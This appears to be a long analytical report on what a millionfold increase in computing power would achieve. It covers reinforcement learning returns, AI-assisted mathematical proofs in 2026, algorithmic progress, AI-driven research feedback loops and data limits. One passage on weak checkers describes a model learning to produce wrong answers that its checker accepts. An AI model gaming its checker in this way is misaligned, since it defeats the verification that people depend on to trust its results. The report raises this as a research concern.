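Since 2024, developers have put much of their extra computation into reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. This can let a model surpass the people whose text it learned from, but each attempt may run to thousands of tokens and reveal only whether the answer was right.

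Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the returns to computing power from charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. When o1 used 100 times as much inference compute, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much compute. This estimate fits a later chart for o3, the next model, whose score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

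Ord then compared this with the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times as much training on text. He estimated that a gain of the same size would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or a million times as much reinforcement learning. A millionfold increase in all three would give three such steps from text, two from inference and one from reinforcement learning, though nobody has shown that these gains can be added together. Ord called his conversion an educated guess. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis, so he had to work from the slopes.

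Ord thought that scaling up reinforcement learning had been cheap but was about to become expensive. At first, developers spent so little on it that a tenfold increase raised the total cost of training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of training on text. By Grok 4, reinforcement learning cost about as much as training on text. The next tenfold increase would make the whole run 5.5 times as expensive, and each later one would multiply the total cost by nearly ten. Ord considered another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning impossible for the foreseeable future. The forecast assumes this same increase, which he estimated would improve models about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

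The returns Ord describes are logarithmic, since each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. This is compatible with the rapid growth in time horizons. If the tasks in a test range from one minute to 1,000 hours and are spread evenly across the orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in a model's time horizon adds the same number of percentage points to its score. For automating research, the length of the tasks a model can complete matters more than its score.

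Returns from a single training method may be even worse than logarithmic. Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement-learning runs that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total. Scores rose, then levelled off below 100%. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. In the simplest curve of this kind, if a given amount of computation achieves half the possible gain, 100 times as much achieves 99% of it. A further 10,000-fold increase would add less than one percentage point. To improve much more, developers would need a larger model, harder problems or a better method.

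AI has nevertheless improved quickly since Ord wrote in October 2025. Developers may have found more efficient kinds of reinforcement learning, or they may have spent more. They no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell which, so his estimates of how much AI improves with more computing power may not apply to current models.

### More attempts and more time

A laboratory can also use extra computation without training anything, by asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, a millionfold increase in computation could therefore raise the chance of success from one in a million to 63%. Extra attempts do not help if the model would never try anything that solves the problem.

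The laboratory must still recognise the correct answer. Suppose a program checks the million attempts and wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000. It will pass about 1,000 wrong answers along with the single right one. Choosing the most common answer would not help, because the right answer appears only once. The laboratory gets the full benefit of a million attempts only if the checker wrongly accepts fewer than about one bad answer in a million.

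Longer reasoning is usually more efficient than starting again, because the model can build on partial results and abandon approaches that fail. But it also depends on detecting mistakes. In programming the model can run the code, and in mathematics it can have each step checked. In a long argument about the cause of a disease, an early mistake might go undetected.

Mathematicians can check proofs very reliably with Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. An AI system can produce thousands of bad proofs without misleading anybody, because Lean rejects them. People only have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

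### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been stuck for at least ten years. OpenAI estimated that the computation for all ten cost about $2,000, or $200 each. That figure may leave out problems on which the model failed, so it is weak evidence of what a typical open problem would cost to solve.

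A far larger effort followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations do allow this, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is enough to settle the official question.

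OpenAI first had its agents work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the earlier solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the start. The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

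If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing those tokens took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or one two-thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Reading the other agents' messages would add to this. A millionfold increase would therefore allow an enormous number of such efforts. But the computing required may grow quickly with a problem's difficulty. On OpenAI's rough figures, Navier–Stokes took up to 180 times as many agent-hours as the easier fluid problem, even with the easier problem's solution in hand. If each further step in difficulty required another 180 times as much computing, a millionfold increase would be enough for fewer than three steps.

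Two problems are too few to establish a trend, and computation was not the only difference. OpenAI switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Mathematicians had also been close to an answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly using OpenAI's own software. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see their work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

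The proof has held up so far. OpenAI published both a written version and a Lean version, and reports that producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but they had learned little from its 166 pages. The proof also doesn't make airflow easier to simulate. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence. Mathematicians still have to extract that understanding from the proof.

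The most famous problem to be solved was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had tried to prove it and failed, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new related result. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. He chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him, he wrote in a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

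The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how specialists certified it within a day. Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files, two separate tools confirmed that he had proved exactly this statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute had not decided by December whether to award him the prize, because it wrote its rules before such collaborations with AI existed.

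A second announcement that day has weaker support. Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper arguing that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that part of the proof depends on a numerical calculation they had not released in late November, and that nobody outside the team had checked the result.

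Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation the Riemann proof took, as the personal blog Grey Enlightenment emphasises in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The blog still predicts that AI will solve most of the important open problems in mathematics, given enough computing power and expert guidance. The results of 2026 make that much more plausible than it was a year earlier. But Claude succeeded only months after it had failed, using a different version of the model and with a mathematician directing it. Nobody knows whether the first version would have succeeded with a million times as many attempts.

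Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a large part of mathematics and programming, including some of the work of improving AI, but much less of medicine, where researchers have nothing like Lean. If a model proposed a million treatments for a disease, researchers would still have to find out which one worked.

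## Would better algorithms come with the extra hardware?

Scaling laws such as the Chinchilla law predict what more computation would achieve if algorithms stayed the same. But algorithms have kept improving, and the improvements account for much of the past progress in AI, chess and particle physics. If a millionfold increase in hardware also brought better algorithms, it would achieve far more than the scaling laws predict.

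Some forecasters assume that the rate at which algorithms improve doesn't depend on hardware, because people need time to have ideas. If so, a laboratory that received a million times the hardware tomorrow would not get better algorithms any sooner. Others assume that the rate does depend on hardware, because researchers find better algorithms by trying many and keeping the ones that work. In that case, the laboratory would benefit from both the extra hardware and the algorithms it discovered with it. The historical record fits both assumptions, because hardware and algorithms have improved together for decades.

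### Algorithms outside AI

Robert Bixby, who helped write two of the leading programs for linear programming, estimated that between 1988 and 2004 computers became about 1,600 times faster and the algorithms about 3,300 times faster, for a combined speed-up of more than 5 million times. Progress then slowed. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) puts the gain from hardware at about 20-fold and the gain from algorithms at about ninefold for linear programming and 50-fold for problems in which some of the answers must be whole numbers.

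Algorithms for many other problems have improved much less. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. Each family solves one kind of problem, such as sorting a list. About half had improved little or not at all. The share that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% of families for 1,000 items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

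A better algorithm often saves more on larger problems because the work grows more slowly with problem size. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n × log₂ n cuts the work by a factor of about 100 for 1,000 items and about 50,000 for a million. People with faster computers tend to work on larger problems, so they gain more from the same improvement.

None of this shows that hardware produces the ideas. A mathematician with pencil and paper can find a faster way to sort a list. But chess programmers depend heavily on experiments. Stockfish's developers test a proposed change to the program, one of the strongest in the world, by having the old and new versions play thousands of games against each other. A modern program running on a 1994 computer with a 486 processor might have matched Kasparov, but programmers with only such computers would have struggled to develop it.

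### How fast AI algorithms improve

AI researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much less computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019.

For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues collected results from hundreds of models and fitted a scaling law that allowed efficiency to improve over time. They credited algorithms with any improvement that growth in model size and training text could not explain. They estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. But newer models also tend to be larger, so this method can count effects of size as effects of time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the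 estimated gain about ten times smaller.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several newer estimates, which differ even more. The table extends each rate over 8.6 years, the time the largest training run would take to grow a millionfold if it grew fivefold each year.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Gain over 8.6 years |
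|---|---|---|
| Computation to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | about 100 times |
| Computation to match GPT-2 at predicting text, 2019–2026 | 2.5x | about 3,000 times |
| Efficiency of language models at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | about 7,500 times |
| Efficiency at completing long software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5x | about 47,000 times |
| All stages of developing a model, estimated in 2026 | 10x | about 400 million times |

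The last two estimates both cover all stages of developing a model, including the training that follows text prediction, yet one is almost three times the other. Newer estimates are hard to check because developers have published little about the computation behind their models since 2024. If the tenfold estimate is right and the pace continues, algorithms alone will provide a millionfold gain in six years. At the rate estimated for image recognition, the same gain would take about 25 years.

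### Ideas that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Going from an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, to a transformer with all the modern features reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even including published estimates for ideas they had not tested, such as better training data, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

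Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared networks at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the typical large model of 2023 and estimated that the early transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between parameters and text cut it by another factor of 3.7. All the improvements together cut it by a factor of about 3,360, compared with only about 20 for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

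The 2023 model in this calculation used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, 1.3 million times as much as the small run. A millionfold increase in computation therefore increased the benefit of the same ideas about 170-fold. This is the best evidence that extra hardware makes existing ideas more beneficial.

However, today's scaling laws describe transformers, so the gains they predict already include the transformer's growing advantage. Adding this bonus to those gains would count it twice. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the choice of comparison can be, using a series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement that makes each of them twice as efficient. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but makes no progress compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always exactly twice as efficient as they are.

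To gain more from better algorithms, researchers would need an idea whose advantage over the transformer grows with scale. They might already have tried one and dropped it because it performed no better in a small test. More hardware would let them test such ideas at the scale where they work, which supports the view that hardware determines how fast progress happens.

The 3,360-fold estimate is uncertain. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate when extrapolated to the models of 2023. With better settings, the LSTMs might also have kept up with the transformers for longer. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in the slope in their historical data and found them negligible. But their data mix models that differ in many ways at once, so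 the controlled experiment is better evidence that the slopes differ, even if it cannot show by how much.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms have favoured large training runs, but suggest that developers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have found ways to make small runs more efficient. In that case, the record reflects what researchers chose to work on rather than what hardware made possible.

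### Researchers and computers

How much more research a laboratory can do with extra hardware depends on how easily computation can replace researchers' work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation and a laboratory responds by using 2% more computation per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, computation and researchers are substitutes, so a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with plenty of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the work.

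With computation K, researchers' labour L and equal weights for both, a standard formula for research effort is

R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose computing power (K) rises a millionfold while the number of researchers stays the same. At σ = 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. As σ approaches 1, the gain approaches 1,000-fold. At σ = 0.5, research effort only doubles, and the laboratory would have far more computing power than its staff could use, because people would still have to think of experiments and interpret the results.

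Most of the debate concerns the opposite case, in which AI supplies almost unlimited research labour but the number of chips stays fixed. If labour cannot substitute for computation, a shortage of computing power for experiments will soon limit progress. This objection is much weaker against a millionfold increase in hardware, but only if AI can do all of the research work, because the extra chips could then run both the experiments and the AI researchers.

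Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They checked how computation per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computation and researchers strong substitutes.

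They then counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its best model, instead of counting its total research computation, because results from small experiments may not carry over to larger models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

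The forecast depends heavily on which version is correct. If experiments must be nearly as large as the final training run, a laboratory that uses its extra hardware to make both a million times larger can run no more experiments than before. It would get a much larger model, but its research would not speed up. It could run more experiments only by keeping its models smaller than the hardware allows.

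Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure. An estimate by Epoch AI suggests that the assumed ratio was also far too low, with experiments using about 90% of OpenAI's research and training computation in 2024. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed its result.

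In their study of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues treat experiments as the only input to better algorithms. In their model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computation. OpenAI's computation grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year while algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 3.5, so the multiple is log 3.5 / log 3.3, or about 1.05. If hardware does set the pace of algorithmic progress, a millionfold increase in experimental computation would eventually make algorithms about 2 million times more efficient.

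That would be an enormous bonus, but it follows from the assumption, not from separate evidence. The same growth rates would appear if algorithms had improved independently of hardware. The model also predicts that less hardware would slow progress. Using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

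### When AI does the research

AI can now do some of the researchers' work. This could create a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating with no extra hardware or staff. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

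Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. Each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, which is one unit on a natural-log scale, adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop is therefore strong enough if each point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

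The actual gain seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while early 2025 studies had found no clear benefit from AI. The best Claude models gained 16 points over that period, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues point out that even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains. A wider survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

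The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by its staff's coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, the threshold is higher than 15%.

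A loop that cannot sustain itself can still enlarge an initial gain. At 9% per point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. Each gain then leads to another 0.56 times as large, measured in orders of magnitude, and the series 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to 2.3. A lasting tenfold increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms about 200 times better instead of ten. A partial loop like this may be enough for the forecast, since the extra hardware would start it.

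More hardware helps less if AI agents doing research run out of ideas. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with an easily measured result. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed. If future agents also stop making progress early, running a million times as many of them will mostly produce the same discoveries.

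People can also limit how fast research goes. At Anthropic, AI now writes code faster than the staff can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the project would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Buying more chips to run an existing AI system is like the first kind and leaves people with the same tasks. To reduce those tasks, a laboratory must use its chips to train a more capable system.

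Anthropic has started publishing an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. The index has a six-level scale. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached full autonomy in any area, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based the index on internal messages and other work records.

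The increase is striking, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly algorithms improve. Claude may be leading the easiest quarter of the work, or doing work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Still, it would be a mistake to expect faster research only once AI is fully autonomous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

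### How much better could algorithms get?

Even a strong feedback loop must stop when algorithms approach the best possible ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that better software could still increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, equivalent to two successive millionfold increases in hardware. Forethought calls the paper a rough note.

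It first estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP during a lifetime of learning. This estimate matches Cotra's lowest anchor and depends on how much computation a brain performs each second. Joe Carlsmith's report gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the lifetime figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The lifetime figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began.

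Next, Forethought compared the brain with a future model it called GPT-6. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and another increase of that size gives about 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of the model's operations were only as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn 100,000 times as efficiently, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement. The result depends heavily on the choice of model. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so using it instead would leave only 2.7 orders of magnitude. Both comparisons are rough, because language models know far more facts than any person but usually need many more examples to learn something new.

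Finally, Forethought added four to ten orders of magnitude because the best possible algorithm should learn much more efficiently than a brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they learn from imperfect material, and their brains are limited by the size of the skull and the energy they get from food. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but not to expect any particular amount. The estimate for this step alone spans a factor of a million. Adding it to the five orders from the comparison gives nine to 15, and Forethought took the midpoint, 12.

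Starting from Grok 4, the total gain would be about seven to 13 orders of magnitude. Even the low end would exceed a millionfold, but it rests on the guess that algorithms can become at least 10,000 times as efficient as the brain. At threefold a year, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years. These gains would directly benefit only the AI route, since a more efficient way to train a language model does not reduce the number of grid points in an aircraft simulation.

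## Would there be enough data to use the extra computing power?

However fast the chips and however good the algorithms, an AI system needs something to learn from. The Chinchilla team's advice comes to about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the best amount of text for a budget of C FLOP is

D = √(20C / 6).

A training run a million times larger therefore needs about a thousand times as much text. For 5 × 10³² FLOP, a million times the computation used to train Grok 4, the formula gives 41,000 trillion tokens. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, including trillions that earlier Qwen models had written. DeepSeek (2026) used 33 trillion for its largest V4 model.

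### How much text there is

People have written far less than 41 quadrillion tokens of usable public text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the amount of text on an average page. They judged that only 10% to 40% of this text was good enough for training, then raised the total because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, gives the same range.

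| Source | Tokens | Needed for a millionfold larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3's training text | 36 trillion | 1,100 times as much |
| Usable public text, counting repeats | 300 trillion | 140 times as much |
| All text online, including private posts and messages | 3.1 quadrillion | 13 times as much |
| The same, plus online images and video | 4.75 quadrillion | 9 times as much |
| Epoch AI's highest estimate for 2030 | 20 quadrillion | twice as much |

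The third and fourth rows include much data that developers could not use. Private messages belong to competing companies, and training on them would violate the senders' privacy. The conversion from video to text is also a guess. Villalobos and colleagues counted a second of video as 30 tokens, but nobody knows whether a model learns as much from it as from 30 tokens of text. The last row is the top of a range that starts at 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculated that the top of the range would allow a training run of 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is less than half of what the forecast assumes.

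Paying people to write more would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Those typists would need more than 400 years to write 41 quadrillion tokens.

There is enough public data for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4. That covers two of the six orders of magnitude in a millionfold increase.

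### Learning more from the same text

A developer who runs out of text can still make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to another 100-fold increase in computing power, after which progress would level off. By the Chinchilla formula, if a run of 5 × 10³² FLOP used only 300 trillion tokens, the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ parameters, and more than 95% of the remaining reducible loss would come from the shortage of text, so even an infinitely large model could barely do better. Without new data or better methods, a millionfold increase would therefore achieve at most about as much as a 10,000-fold one.

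Training on the same text again helps for a while. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, measured how quickly repeated text loses its value. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes through the text are nearly as good as fresh text, useful gains continue until about 16 passes, and they end at about 40. The 300 trillion estimate already allows for repetition, so this gain can't be added to it.

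In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a language model could get with fixed data and unlimited computation. They trained models on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, extra computation eventually made the models worse at predicting new text, because they memorised the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss with these settings was 3.75.

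Kim and colleagues then raised weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models once again did better than smaller ones, and the loss approached 3.43 as the models grew. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text. They estimated a loss of 3.17 for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

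To match that, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text. This figure is an extrapolation, but five models they trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, together did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text. In a separate test, they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored 40.6% on three sets of problems, compared with 39.2% for one trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion.

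These are large savings, but the forecast needs much larger ones. A fivefold gain would make 300 trillion tokens as good as 1.5 quadrillion, but the larger run needs 27 times that. The experiments also used at most 1.6 billion tokens, so applying their results to the whole web means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude.

Later work confirms that extra computation can keep helping, though slowly. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and got worse with more computation. By averaging models and adjusting the settings to their size, Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 with the same computation and just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

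People learn from far fewer words than language models do, so much better methods must exist. A teenager has heard perhaps a few hundred million words, about a hundred-thousandth of the amount used to train Qwen3. A method that learned as efficiently from text would end the shortage, but nobody has found one yet.

### Text written by models

AI could also write the missing text. A model using a trillion parameters per token could produce 41 quadrillion tokens with about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, one six-thousandth of the computation in the planned run, so producing enough text would not be an obstacle. People disagree about whether a model can learn anything from text that another model made up.

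Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known reason for doubt in 2023. They trained a model on another model's output, trained a third on the output of the second, and so on. The text became increasingly uniform and eventually turned into nonsense, a process they called model collapse. Rare things disappear first. If a fact has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each document, a sample of 1,000 documents will miss it 37% of the time. The next model's training data then lacks that fact, so the model can't pass it on.

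The experiment replaced most or all of the human text in each generation, which no sensible developer would do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original text and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. They also showed mathematically that, in a simple linear model, the error grows without limit when each generation's data replace the last. If the data accumulate instead, each generation adds less error than the one before, in the proportions 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first error.

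Newer experiments show that generated text can improve models somewhat, beyond just avoiding collapse. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model performed better than the first. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They started with 5 billion tokens of real text and used a rewriting model trained only on that text. On real text alone, a model with 3 billion parameters got worse after three passes through the data. With the rewrites, it did better at every level of computation they tested.

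Rewriting a text can help a model even when it adds no facts about the world. One reading leaves much of the content unlearned, and seeing it in a new form helps the model learn more of it. Some rewrites also carry information that the rewriter learned elsewhere. In another of Roberts and colleagues' experiments, training only on rewrites roughly halved the error on computer code, but that rewriter had learned from large collections of code that were missing from the web pages, so the knowledge still came from people.

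Rephrased text can also speed up learning. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times faster. A thousand rewrites of every chemistry paper might produce a model that understands chemistry much better than today's, but they will not include the result of an experiment that nobody has done. That limit matters more to the forecast than the faster training.

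### When a checker supplies the data

Computers can produce new knowledge when they can also test it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. It needed no human games because the rules determine who has won, so each result gave it new information. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems works similarly. According to Epoch AI, people supplied DeepSeek's R1 model with tens of millions of tokens of problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens of training data.

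For checkable goals, then, a shortage of human text need not stop progress. The recent proofs in mathematics support this, since nobody could have copied them from the web. Developers still need problems of the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. But AI systems can generate problems too, and a checker works just as well on those.

A weak checker is much less useful. Suppose a model answers 10% of medical questions correctly, and another AI system checks the answers. If the checker accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, 64% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Training the model on the accepted answers teaches it to write answers that the checker will accept, whether or not they are right. More computation makes this worse if the model uses it to find wrong answers that the checker accepts.

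Physical simulations can also produce data for training AI models. For the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, Meta and its partners ran more than 100 million calculations with density functional theory, using about 6 billion hours of processor time. AI models trained on the results can estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original calculations. A millionfold increase in computing power would allow far larger datasets, and more accurate methods for small molecules. But an AI model trained on simulations inherits their errors, so this works only where scientists already have equations they trust.

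### What AlphaFold learned from

Proteins are the best example of how learning can replace calculation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The laws governing its atoms are well known, so a computer could in principle simulate the folding. But each time step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps, one after another. In 2011, a group led by David Shaw used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins, none longer than 80 amino acids. Typical human proteins have several hundred amino acids and often fold much more slowly.

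DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. In the 2020 round of the protein contest, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of many laboratory measurements. Training the final version took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Even if those cores had run at peak speed throughout, they would have performed less than a 60,000th of the computation used for Grok 4.

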